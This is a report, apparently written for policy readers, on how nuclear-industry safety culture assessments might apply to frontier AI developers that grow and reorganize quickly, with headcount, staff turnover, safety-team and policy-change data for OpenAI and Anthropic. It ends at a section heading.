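# Judging safety culture at AI developers that grow and reorganize rapidly

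## What a safety culture assessment involves and what it assumes about the organization

A safety culture assessment is an attempt to judge whether people in an organization put safety first when doing so takes extra time or money, based on what they do, write and report. The practice comes from the nuclear industry. *Development of a safety culture model and measure* (Shaw, 2023) dates the concept to the aftermath of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and nuclear regulators and operators have since developed questionnaires, interview methods and timetables for assessing it.

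The same question arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If a public authority had to decide whether such a company may continue its work, it would rely on a finding, meaning a dated conclusion about the developer's safety culture. On the day of the decision, the evidence behind that finding might be a year old, or even five. By then, some of the people the assessors met may have left, and new managers may run the safety teams. Nuclear regulators also face this delay, but the workforce at nuclear sites turns over slowly, whereas a frontier AI developer can nearly double its staff in a year.

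### Culture and climate

Safety culture is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organization gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals. Safety climate is the part of safety culture that a survey can measure: what staff say, at one point in time, about how safety is treated in practice.

Safety climate and safety culture can differ widely, as an invented example shows. At an AI developer, 88% of staff agree with the statement "My manager would back me if I held up a release over a safety concern," which is a good climate result. The assessors then read the records of the last ten releases in which a tester asked for more time, and find that the release date moved once. When asked, none of the testers find this strange. They have learned to ask for no more time than the schedule already has to spare. This habit is part of the company's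 culture, but the survey didn't detect it, even though everyone answered honestly.

Regulators differ on whether an organization must put safety first to have a "safety culture". Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, says in its 2025 guide for inspectors, *Safety culture assessment and improvement*, that an organization has a safety culture only once its underlying assumptions lead people at every level to favour safety over competing goals. The first principle in the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *REGDOC-2.1.2, Safety Culture* is that every organization has one. The Canadian usage suits an assessor better because it leaves open what the assessor will find.

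Both regulators would accept that the deepest layer of safety culture, its underlying assumptions, is the hardest to assess. ONR says these assumptions come from ways of working that succeeded in the past, and go unspoken because people take them for granted. A nuclear assessment therefore requires more than a questionnaire.

### How assessors carry out a nuclear assessment

Assessors usually begin with documents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists many in its April 2025 inspection procedure for plants whose performance has declined. Its teams ask for every culture or leadership assessment from the past five years, a year of minutes from senior management meetings, redacted performance reviews, and the papers that show what managers' bonuses depend on. Minutes are useful because they record choices, such as whether managers paid for a repair when the budget was tight.

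The assessors then survey staff, who rate statements on a five-point scale, and break the answers down by site, function, age and length of service. Operators normally send the questionnaire to the whole workforce, in which case ONR regards a completion rate above 30% as adequate. For operators that prefer to draw a sample, ONR gives the example of a workforce of 1,000, which needs 400 respondents for a 5% margin of error at 99% confidence. The formula assumes a random sample from a fixed population. A 30% response to a survey sent to everyone is not a random sample, because the people who ignored it may think differently from those who answered, and more replies of the same kind would not correct that.

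Assessors then use the survey results to guide the interviews. If one facility scores far above the rest, they go there to find out why. ONR calls this approach sequential explanatory analysis. It holds that a survey alone will usually fall short of the required standard, except when a repeat survey tracks progress after a full assessment. Assessors continue interviewing until they stop gaining new insights, which researchers call saturation. ONR estimates that an experienced assessor will reach this point after roughly 16 one-to-one interviews or eight focus groups of six to 12 people, with more needed if the organization has several sites. It also warns against relying on volunteers, since people who hold back often have the views most worth hearing. Operators can address this with targeted invitations. The NRC selects focus-group participants at random and assigns different assessors to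 two groups from the same department.

Assessors observe events such as shift handovers and board meetings to learn what people may not report about themselves. NRC teams also count specific behaviors, such as how often supervisors mention safety in the briefing before a risky job, or how often managers in a meeting bring up deadlines compared with safety.

Then the assessors compare the sources, which is the step that turns a pile of impressions into a finding. The NRC has the clearest rule for it. At least two assessors, working independently, must examine each trait of the culture by at least two methods. The NRC calls an insight valid when different methods give consistent results, and reliable when different assessors do. Where results conflict, the lead assessor adds interviews, documents or observations until the team can explain the conflict. Three patterns worry the NRC most:

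- senior managers whose attitudes and behaviour are at odds with any of the traits;
- a single critical department, such as operations or engineering, with weaknesses in several traits;
- some weakness in several traits across the majority of departments.

The final step is the report. ONR expects the assessment team to take its findings first to senior managers, who then present them to the workforce in sessions that allow debate. It expects the experts involved to typically hold a qualification in organizational psychology. It also wants independent assessors to be "culturally distinct" from the operator, because people who work inside a culture share the assumptions they would have to uncover.

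### The Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory

Britain's current tool for the survey step is the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned it in 2022 because it was dissatisfied with the surveys operators were using. Some had never been properly tested statistically, and research on a widely used international model had found that several of its attributes did not relate to the headings they were grouped under.

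*Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)*, by Siegl, Clarke and colleagues, describes how a team at Alliance Manchester Business School built the questionnaire. The team reviewed earlier models, interviewed ten experts, and talked to staff at eight operators about what safety culture meant in their daily work. They then asked 14 employees and contractors to fill in a draft while thinking aloud. People kept explaining that their answer about "leaders" depended on which leaders, so the team split the questions between senior leadership and line management. The team cut the draft from 90 items to 68 after a first survey (952 responses, eight operators), and to 60 after a second in April 2023 (3,480 responses, 15 operators). According to Shaw, who led the project for ONR, all 17 organizations that run Britain's 35 licensed sites took part at some stage.

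The 60 items cover six dimensions: senior leadership, line management, immersion (whether staff feel valued and engaged), accountability, challenge and reporting. Averages from the April 2023 survey illustrate what the instrument can detect. On a scale from 1 to 5, staff gave line managers 4.28 for matching their behaviour to their words on safety, and senior leaders 3.59. They rated how safe it felt to raise a concern at 3.81, and their confidence that anyone would act on it at 3.44.

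Siegl and colleagues tested the assessment in two ways. In the first test, scores on the six dimensions accounted for 48% of the variation in how employees rated their organization's safety performance, and 17% of the variation in how they rated their own. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people supplied the culture scores and the performance ratings, and someone who is fed up with an employer will mark down both. In the second, better test, 67 ONR inspectors rated the safety performance of the operators they inspect, and the operators they rated highly also scored higher on all six dimensions. The team had also wanted to use incident data, but serious incidents are rare and operators record safety data too differently to compare.

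Both tests compare organizations with one another around a single date. Neither checked whether an operator's score from April 2023 still described it two years later. That may be a minor omission for a slow-changing site, but it is the main gap for anyone who wants to rely on an old score.

The study also measured the overlap between climate and culture by correlating NISCI scores with an established safety climate scale. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.84 for the questions about line managers, so those questions measure something close to climate. It was between 0.54 and 0.58 for the questions about senior leadership.

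ONR's *New safety culture model and measure developed for Great Britain’s nuclear industry* (2023) announces the questionnaire's release to operators, and ONR's *New safety culture measurement tool developed for Britain’s nuclear industry* (2025) announces the June 2025 launch of the software that runs it. The full questionnaire takes about 20 minutes, and shorter versions have 30 and 15 items. Both employees and contractors can answer. ONR's *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2025) explains that the software produces a report automatically once it has ten responses, but ONR cautions against comparing a small team with the industry averages, because one unhappy member can lower its score. The same caution would apply to an AI developer's safety team of a dozen people.

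A year after the tool's launch, over half of Britain's licensed nuclear sites and several suppliers had adopted it, according to ONR's *Improving nuclear safety culture with the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory* (2026). Adoption is voluntary, and ONR's inspectors can encourage operators to use the tool but cannot require it.

An AI developer could not use the questionnaire as it is. Shaw says other hazardous industries might adapt it, but warns that the results may be inaccurate unless researchers test it again in the new setting. The original took about three years to go from commission to software.

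### The nuclear timetable

A finding's age when someone uses it depends on the assessment interval and the reporting delay. The assessment interval is the time from the start of one full assessment to the start of the next. The reporting delay is the time from collecting the evidence to delivering the finding.

ONR lets operators choose the interval between assessments but sets minimums. To avoid giving staff too many questionnaires, its typical schedule uses the 60-item survey with interviews in year one, 15 items in year two, 30 in year three and 15 in year four, then repeats the full exercise in year five. In Canada, CNSC (2018) requires nuclear power plants to conduct "comprehensive, systematic and rigorous" assessments at least every five years.

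Regulators also look at culture within wider reviews. ONR expects a periodic safety review, which checks a whole plant, to cover culture along with the condition of the equipment, the safety case and the management arrangements. These reviews can be years apart. Bruce Power's *Periodic Safety Review* reports that the regulator accepted one review from the large Canadian operator in September 2017, and that the company timed the next for 2026, ahead of its licence renewal.

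Peer reviews are looser. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends a team to organizations that ask for one, and its *ISCA review mission* describes the aim as an agreed view of the organization's culture. According to IAEA's *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety*, an operator can also add a short culture module to a broader IAEA review of its operations. Follow-up can be slow. At the Dutch operator EPZ, IAEA reviewers completed a follow-up visit that included safety culture 38 months after the original mission.

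| Activity | Who carries it out | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full self-assessment, Britain | Operator | At least every 5 years | ONR |
| Full independent assessment, Britain | Outside body, or an internal unit with outside members | At least every 10 years | ONR |
| Short survey, Britain | Operator | Every year | ONR |
| Full culture assessment, Canada | Power plant operator | At least every 5 years | CNSC |
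| Periodic safety review of the whole plant, Canada | Operator, for the regulator's acceptance | Every 10 years | Bruce Power |
| Regulator's own culture assessment, United States | NRC team | After performance deficiencies | NRC |
| Independent Safety Culture Assessment | IAEA team | On request | IAEA |
| Follow-up to a peer review, Netherlands | IAEA team | 38 months after the review (one case) | IAEA |
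| Reporting delay, Britain | Assessors to senior managers, then managers to staff | No set number of days in the advice on communicating findings | ONR |

As the last row shows, ONR specifies who should hear the findings and in what order, but not how quickly. When full assessments are five years apart, a few months of analysis add little to the age of the findings.

### What the timetable takes for granted

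A five-year minimum is reasonable only if the organization at the end of the period is recognizably the one that was assessed. Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, lists among its principles that culture "changes over time." Its approach assumes that culture changes slowly and that a short yearly survey will catch the exceptions. At least four conditions must hold for those assumptions to be reasonable.

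A safety culture assessment assumes that staff turnover is low. If an operator of constant size loses a hypothetical 5% of its remaining original staff each year, about 77% of the people on site after five years were there when the assessors came. If the company doubles within a year, the figure falls to 50% even if nobody leaves. Rapid growth can also weaken the way a culture is maintained. ONR describes colleagues applying social pressure to bring someone's behaviour back into line, and that works best when long-serving staff far outnumber newcomers.

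A periodic safety review assumes that the plant will operate for a long time. ONR expects the review to look ahead at least ten years, and in less detail to the end of the facility's life. Planning that far ahead would not make sense for equipment that the operator meant to replace in eighteen months.

Assessors need procedures to be stable, because much of what they measure is how well people understand and follow them. One part of the NISCI measures whether workers understand the safety rules and comply with them. NRC observers record how often staff use a procedure in the required manner. If the rules are three weeks old, a poor result may mean only that people have not learned them yet.

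An assessment also requires agreement on what good practice is. ONR asks its inspectors to judge whether the operator's overall approach is broadly consistent with relevant good practice. Operators can compare their NISCI scores with an industry average, and ONR advises them to look into any result at least one standard deviation below it. For confidence in reporting, the average across operators is 3.64 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so the threshold is 3.32. The December 2025 edition of the guide still uses a benchmark from the April 2023 survey, which is reasonable if the industry as a whole changes very little. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers to compare, so an average and a standard deviation would be based on very little data.

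Nuclear practice also departs from this picture in places, and regulators have had to adjust. When a reactor shuts down for refuelling, contractors come in for a few weeks to do safety-critical work without long experience of the site's culture. It therefore makes sense that the NISCI includes them and that the NRC asks how managers supervise supplemental personnel.

A new owner can change the board, the budget and the safety culture survey while the control room crew stays the same. ONR notes that some parent companies require their sites to use a group-wide survey, and it encourages those sites to alternate that survey with the NISCI. Without this, a change of ownership could leave an operator with two sets of scores that nobody can compare. NRC teams request a year of internal correspondence about significant organizational changes and review the site's history of job cuts. Nuclear operators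 also control reorganizations by checking them in advance against a record of the posts and skills the site needs.

The nuclear industry has almost forty years of practice, but it is least well equipped for new operators, its closest parallel to young frontier AI developers, and has little guidance for them. *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), from the World Association of Nuclear Operators, says that the existing guidance on reviews before start-up is written for the reviewers and gives no practical guidelines to the managers of the plant under review. The industry also had not systematically collected the lessons of earlier start-ups. The problem will probably grow. In his foreword to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Mutual Impact of Nuclear Regulatory Bodies and License Holders* (2024), the agency's director-general expects "new types of licensees" to make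 regulators' work harder.

### What a finding could contribute to a licence

A licence is legal permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. An authority grants it to a named holder on stated conditions and can revoke it. Nuclear regulators consider safety culture at several points over the life of a licence.

Before receiving a licence, an applicant for a major nuclear facility in Canada must describe how its management system will promote safety culture. There may be no operating workforce to survey at that stage, so the regulator judges a plan. Once the licence is granted, safety culture can become a condition of it. CNSC states that its culture requirements bind existing facilities only if the licence or its supporting documents include them. In Britain, Parliament has not written safety culture into law, but every nuclear site licence requires adequate staff and money for safe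 operation, and management systems that give due priority to safety. ONR infers a duty to assess culture from those conditions.

Renewal is a natural time for the authority to ask for fresh evidence, as with Bruce Power's ten-year review. Culture findings are hardest to use for suspension. Under the NRC procedure, a team that finds consistent weaknesses in culture can state that they contributed to particular failures at the plant. The failures are the legal basis for suspension, and the culture finding helps the authority explain them and judge whether they will recur. The NRC also considered culture before it let the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio restart.

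An authority that used NISCI-style scores for any of this would be going beyond the tool's stated purpose. ONR presents it as an aid to leadership discussion, and states that it sets no targets and represents no regulatory judgement. Staff who fill it in today have little reason to slant their answers, but they might have one if their employer's licence depended on the result.

As of October 2026, frontier AI developers do not hold licences that depend on their safety culture. A government that wanted to introduce such licences would have to decide, among other things, how long officials may rely on a finding after it is made.

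## Measuring how fast a developer is changing

How long officials can rely on a finding about a developer's safety culture depends partly on how much the developer has changed since assessors collected their evidence. Before interviewing anyone, assessors can start measuring that change by collecting data on headcount growth, departures, the tenure of safety leaders, changes to safety teams and their reporting lines, and changes to written safety rules. These data show how quickly the developer is replacing the people and rules that a finding describes, but they don't describe the culture itself.

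The best records of all five are the developer's own payroll, organization charts and policy archive. Without a licensing regime, an assessor has to ask the developer for them, and may have to start with press reports, LinkedIn pages and documents written for investors.

### Headcount growth

The most reliable public figures come from Anthropic, which filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) cites the filing's headcounts of roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, an increase of about 5.6-fold in 21 months.

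The public figures for OpenAI's headcount come from journalists. The Information, a technology news site, put the company's staff at roughly 4,000 in January 2026. Two months later, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) described a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed sources, that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. Plans can slip, so an assessor who arrives in December should use the payroll figure rather than the planned 8,000.

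Total headcount can mislead because it doesn't show which teams the new people join. Tetley lists product development, engineering, research and sales as the main areas for OpenAI's hiring. If most of the newcomers sell subscriptions, the teams that test models may have barely grown. Total headcount may be misleading for Anthropic too. Its spending on sales, marketing and partnerships rose 26-fold in a year, to $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*. That spending covers more than salaries, so it can't show how many salespeople joined, but monthly headcount by function would.

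Headcount also leaves out people who work for the developer but are not on its payroll. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, and iProUP's *Anthropic supera a Apple y Meta con u$s6,6 millones de ingresos* (2026) points out that many of the workers behind that infrastructure are not Anthropic employees. An assessor who wants to know who can affect safety also needs a list of contractors.

Personnel costs are a poor substitute for a headcount, partly because the cost of paying people in shares depends on what the shares are worth. Anthropic's personnel costs rose 486% in a year, which the company attributes to hiring, but $1.9 billion of the increase was stock-based compensation, compared with $510 million in cash. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that stock made up nearly two-thirds of personnel costs in the latest quarter and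 gives a headcount of around 5,300.

### The remaining share

Two headcounts and a rate of departures are enough to estimate the remaining share, the fraction of today's staff who were already employed when the assessors collected their evidence. If N₀ people worked at the developer then, and a fraction s of them still do, N₀ × s of the original staff remain. Dividing by today's staff, N₁, gives:

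remaining share = (N₀ × s) / N₁

If the company loses a fraction a of those people each year, then s = (1 − a)^t after t years.

Under OpenAI's reported plan, its workforce would grow from 4,500 in March to 8,000 in December. If we assume for illustration that 15% of staff leave each year, the share who remain after nine months (0.75 years) is s = 0.85^0.75, or about 0.885. About 3,980 of the 4,500 people employed in March would therefore still be there in December. About half of the December workforce would have arrived after the evidence was collected in March.

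| Case | Staff at the assessment | Staff at the later date | Time between | Assumed yearly attrition | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported plan | 4,500 | 8,000 | 9 months | 0% | 56% |
| OpenAI's reported plan | 4,500 | 8,000 | 9 months | 15% | 50% |
| OpenAI's reported plan | 4,500 | 8,000 | 9 months | 30% | 43% |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 to September 2026 | 940 | 5,300 | 21 months | 0% | 18% |
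| Anthropic, end of 2024 to September 2026 | 940 | 5,300 | 21 months | 15% | 13% |
| Nuclear plant of constant size | 1,000 (illustrative) | 1,000 | 2 years | 7% | 86% |

The attrition rates in the table are all assumptions. For OpenAI, they matter less than the hiring plan. Doubling attrition from 15% to 30% lowers the remaining share by seven percentage points, while growth alone lowers it by 44. At 7% turnover, the plant would take about nine and a half years to fall to 50%, a level OpenAI would reach in nine months.

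A real attrition rate would be better, but there is much less public evidence on departures than on headcount. Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese newspaper article relaying CNN's reporting, quotes Andrew Benson, whose company Hill.com tracks shareholdings in private firms. He describes departures from Anthropic as very low but gives no rate. If he is right, the true figure for Anthropic is closer to 18% than to 13%. Even if nobody had left, more than four in five of its employees in September 2026 would have joined after the end of 2024.

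EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months, which he thinks raises questions about the company's culture. If Anthropic grew at a steady rate between its two published headcounts and nobody left, it doubled every eight and a half months, so half its employees would have joined in the last eight and a half months. The two estimates roughly agree, but they probably aren't independent, since Kedrosky may have started from the same headcounts.

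The formula also treats all the original staff as equally likely to leave. If people tend to leave in their first year, many of the leavers will be recent hires whom the assessors never met, so company-wide attrition may be a bad guide to how many of the original staff have left. An assessor with staff lists from both dates can skip the formula and count the names that appear on both.

The same calculation for safety staff alone would be more useful, but developers differ in whom they would count as safety staff. Suppose a developer has 200 safety staff at the assessment. Nine months later it has 210, and 70 of the original 200 have left or changed jobs. The remaining share is 130 / 210, or 62%, although the headcount has barely changed.

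In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board. Besides the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other directors, it included five members of staff: Aleksander Madry, Lilian Weng, John Schulman, Matt Knight and Jakub Pachocki. According to the newsletter Obsolete, only Knight and Pachocki were still in the same or similar roles in April 2025, which is 40% of the five after 11 months. Madry had moved to a different job at OpenAI, so counting everyone still employed there would give 60%. Five people are too few to represent a whole safety department, but the difference shows why an assessor should check whether people are still in the same jobs as well as whether they still work for the company.

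### Departures

Public reports of departures rarely include the number of people who stayed. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI in 2026 by August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Twelve departures would be a much higher rate among thirty executives than among a hundred.

Some changes don't become public for weeks. Madry was the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI moved him to other work in July 2024 without announcing it. Obsolete reports that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had been out of the job for about three weeks when he mentioned it on LinkedIn in April 2025. Both men stayed at the company, so neither move would have appeared in an attrition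 rate. But for someone relying on a finding about the Preparedness team, losing its head to another job inside OpenAI matters about as much as losing them to another company.

Outsiders also tend to learn why people left from those with a stake in the explanation. When OpenAI lost several senior people in the summer of 2026, one source told Axios that the company was finally clearing out underperforming leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*). Jan Leike, who left in 2024, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Either account could be true of only some departures. An assessor would do better to ask for the exit interviews of everyone who left a safety job, including those who said nothing in public.

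A low departure rate can be misleading too. Benson attributes Anthropic's low rate to employees knowing how much money they would give up by leaving. Tiền Phong reports that about 5,100 of them, or 96%, held shares worth more than $1 million when Anthropic set its offering price. People may stay for the money whatever they think of the company's approach to safety. That incentive may weaken once they can sell. Employees could sell at most 10% of their shares when trading began on 19 November 2026, so attrition before the listing may be a poor guide to attrition in the following year.

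### Safety teams and their leaders at OpenAI

OpenAI's changes to its safety teams are the best documented of any developer's, mainly because so many people have talked to journalists about them. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists the teams that the company closed before July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left. Chen (2026) covered his exit on 11 July in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The news site Infobae follows the story to October, when Madry came back.

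| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI announces the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and pledges it 20% of the company's computing power | The Next Web |
| Late 2023 | OpenAI sets up the Preparedness team under Madry | Obsolete; Infobae |
| May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike leave, and OpenAI dissolves Superalignment | The Next Web |
| July 2024 | Candela replaces Madry as head of Preparedness | Obsolete |
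| 2024 | Heidecke succeeds Weng as head of safety systems; Weng leaves OpenAI in November | The Next Web; Obsolete |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigns, and OpenAI disbands his AGI Readiness team, which worked on preparing for artificial general intelligence | Obsolete |
| About October 2024 | OpenAI starts the Mission Alignment team (date inferred from its 16-month life) | The Next Web |
| Spring 2025 | Candela steps down; OpenAI spreads preparedness work across several teams and puts governance under a Safety Advisory Group chaired by Sandhini Agarwal | Obsolete |
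| February 2026 | OpenAI disbands Mission Alignment and makes its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist | The Next Web |
| February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro joins from Anthropic to head Preparedness | The Next Web |
| May 2026 | Madry leaves OpenAI | Infobae |
| July 2026 | Heidecke's exit becomes public; safety teams move under Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety; Saachi Jain becomes interim head of safety systems | The Next Web |
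| July 2026 | Agarwal leaves | Axios |
| August 2026 | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI disbanded Preparedness at the end of July; OpenAI denies it | The Next Web |
| August 2026 | The press reports the exits of Achiam and of Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics | Axios |
| October 2026 | David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigns; Madry returns to work on safety with Pachocki, the chief scientist | Infobae |

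None of the three people who headed Preparedness kept the job for a year. Candela held it for about eight months and Scandinaro for about five. Heidecke headed safety systems for two years, and was still in that post when Candela left Preparedness and when Scandinaro arrived about ten months later. An assessor should record tenure separately for each post, because an average across all safety leaders would hide that difference.

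Some short tenures are deliberate. OpenAI gives the chair of its Safety Advisory Group a one-year term to balance continuity with fresh views, and a scheduled handover is less worrying than a sudden exit. Vacancies are easier to miss than departures. Neither Obsolete nor The Next Web names a head of Preparedness for the ten months or so between Candela and Scandinaro. Someone may have filled the post, but an assessor would need to ask who did, or who made the decisions if the post was empty. Madry's new authority is also unclear. He knows the work, but neither he nor Pachocki stated his formal post when they announced his return.

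Closed teams are hard to count. In July, The Next Web listed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment as closed teams at OpenAI. In August, it called Preparedness the third safety structure that OpenAI had taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness, and left out Mission Alignment. The total is three or four, depending on which teams an observer counts and which account of Preparedness they believe.

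The two sides in that dispute agree on how the work was divided, as The Next Web notes. OpenAI's spokesperson said "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and described separate research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times had reported that senior staff in existing teams took over the separate subjects. An assessor would still want to know whether anyone below Jain looks at all of a model's risks together and who can hold up its release, because those answers matter more than whether the group still has a name.

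People also disagree about what a change in reporting lines means. OpenAI's chief research officer told staff in July that integrating safety with model development would give it an earlier and more direct role in decisions about launches. Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. Both arguments have some merit, since a separate team's warnings can be ignored, while a team that reports to the head of research may find it awkward to stop its boss's project. An assessor can't tell from the organization chart whether safety has gained or lost influence, and so should record the date of the change and then check what happened to the next few requests for a delay.

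Public organization charts are of limited help. The Information sells access to a chart of more than 30 people with power at OpenAI, but it leaves out most of the staff who run tests. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework describes the Safety Advisory Group but does not name its members. An assessor therefore needs dated internal charts and the memos that announced each change.

### Written safety rules

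Developers publish their main safety rules, so changes to them are the easiest of the five measures to follow from outside. But one revision can strengthen a policy in one place and weaken it in another. OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, said he was happy overall to see the update, but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was referring to an earlier promise to test versions of its models that had received extra training in a dangerous field such as bioengineering. A company's summary of a revision may not mention a change like this, so the assessor has to compare the two texts clause by clause.

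Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable, took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If an assessor had asked staff in January when they expected the company to pause, their answers would have been out of date by March, even if none of them had left or changed roles.

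A developer's practice can also change while its published rules stay the same. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. It had earlier released Deep Research weeks before publishing a report that described it as a frontier model. Much therefore depends on who decides which models count as frontier models. Also in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI disputed that this was a fair description, according to Obsolete. An assessor who tracks only the published rules would miss both the exemption and the shorter tests, so the request for documents should also cover internal testing schedules and the reasons for each exemption.

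Even staff may not know the rules well. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety work was so compartmentalized that they could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept the promise. One person's account doesn't show how common that was, but it is a reason to ask staff what they think the current rule is before asking whether people follow it.

### Founders and the other developers

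Anthropic's top leadership looks far more stable than OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, will initially be the only members of a company holding 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Two OpenAI co-founders with safety roles, Sutskever and Schulman, left in 2024, although Altman and Greg Brockman are still in charge.

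Founder retention has unusual legal importance at Anthropic. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that four of the seven founders are enough to decide an ordinary question under the share structure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, can elect a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents as leaving the founders largely in control until enough of them depart, after which the trust would run the company. A founder's exit could therefore hasten a change in who makes the final decisions on safety, which is a good reason for an assessor to track all seven.

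Still, the seven founders are about 0.1% of 5,300 employees, and most line managers at Anthropic probably supervise people who arrived within the past year. A founder can also hold a vote without supervising any safety work, so the assessor should check each founder's current job.

The same comparison is difficult for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, because each does its AI work inside a much larger company. Tiền Phong reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had 22,000 employees at the time of its share offering in June 2026, and many of them build rockets. Google DeepMind could double its staff with little effect on the headcount of its parent, Alphabet. An assessor would need figures for the AI unit alone, and a way to count people who move between it and the rest of the group. Otherwise a team that transfers from another division will look like new hires in the AI unit's figures, even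 though the group's total hasn't changed.

An assessor can also learn little from founder retention at these companies. Mark Zuckerberg still runs Meta, but he founded it as a social network, so his tenure is no guide to how long its AI safety staff have been there. At xAI, an assessor would have to track both Elon Musk and the researchers who started the company with him. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, so the power to approve a release could move from DeepMind to Google without any founder leaving.

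Written commitments are easier to compare across developers. In April 2025, Google had not yet published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many then considered the most capable model available. Obsolete cites a Fortune report that this broke the company's voluntary commitments. An outsider can check whether a report has been published without knowing how many people work at Google DeepMind.

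### AI agents as part of the workforce

Employee numbers capture less of the change at a developer once AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, do much of the work. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this. The company's study *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, which means people supplied about one in seven of the hours counted. The word "interactive" suggests that the figure may exclude agents running in the background.

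According to the prospectus, as reported by Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026 came from its model Claude. In the three months to the end of September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If the number of engineers grew 5.6-fold, as total headcount did, the total volume of code would have grown about 250-fold, though the company may have hired proportionally more salespeople.

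All of these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic has a reason to look productive to investors. But misleading investors in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the code figures deserve somewhat more weight than they would in a blog post. They measure volume, however, and a model can write much more code than a careful engineer would for the same task. Headcount growth probably misses a large part of the change, but the figures don't show that Anthropic changed 250 times as much as it would have without AI.

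The agents also do work that a culture assessment would normally cover. Anthropic says that Claude runs experiments, reviews code and automates evaluations and safety audits. If an assessor asks an engineer what she does when a safety test gives an unclear result, her answer may be honest and reassuring but cover only the few results that reach her, because agents have sorted the rest. The assessor needs to know which results a person reads before the company acts on them, and who decided this.

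Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all the output of their Claude agents. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which the researchers call "meta-work". Assessors can learn about an organization's culture from how it decides what to leave unread, because checking more output takes time from other work. An assessment that covers only how colleagues treat one another would miss these decisions.

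Agents can also change much faster than a workforce. When a developer moves its agents to a new model, they can all start behaving differently on the same day. Mowshowitz mentions three versions of Anthropic's Opus model (4.7, 4.8 and 5) in explaining the company's sales in a single quarter, the third of 2026. A developer could keep every employee for a year, which would give it a remaining share of 100%, and still get most of its working hours from models that did not exist when the assessors visited.

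A rough estimate for Anthropic combines both kinds of change. If the company grew at a steady rate between its two published headcounts, at most 37% of its staff in September 2026 were there a year earlier. If people supply one in seven working hours, those employees account for about 5% of all working hours. The 5% figure should not replace the share of staff who remain, because an hour in which a manager decides whether to release a model matters more than an hour of routine coding by an agent. But it gives some idea of how little of the company's current work an assessor could have observed a year earlier.

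Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in its prospectus. It warns that using AI to speed up research may advance its models faster than its ability to develop and check safety measures, as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. New models might also arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies routinely list many risks in such filings, so the warnings are weak evidence about how Anthropic treats safety today. But they do give an assessor reason to ask, in addition to the staff lists, for a record of when each new model started doing the company's internal work and which tasks it took over.

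## How growth, departures and reorganization change a culture

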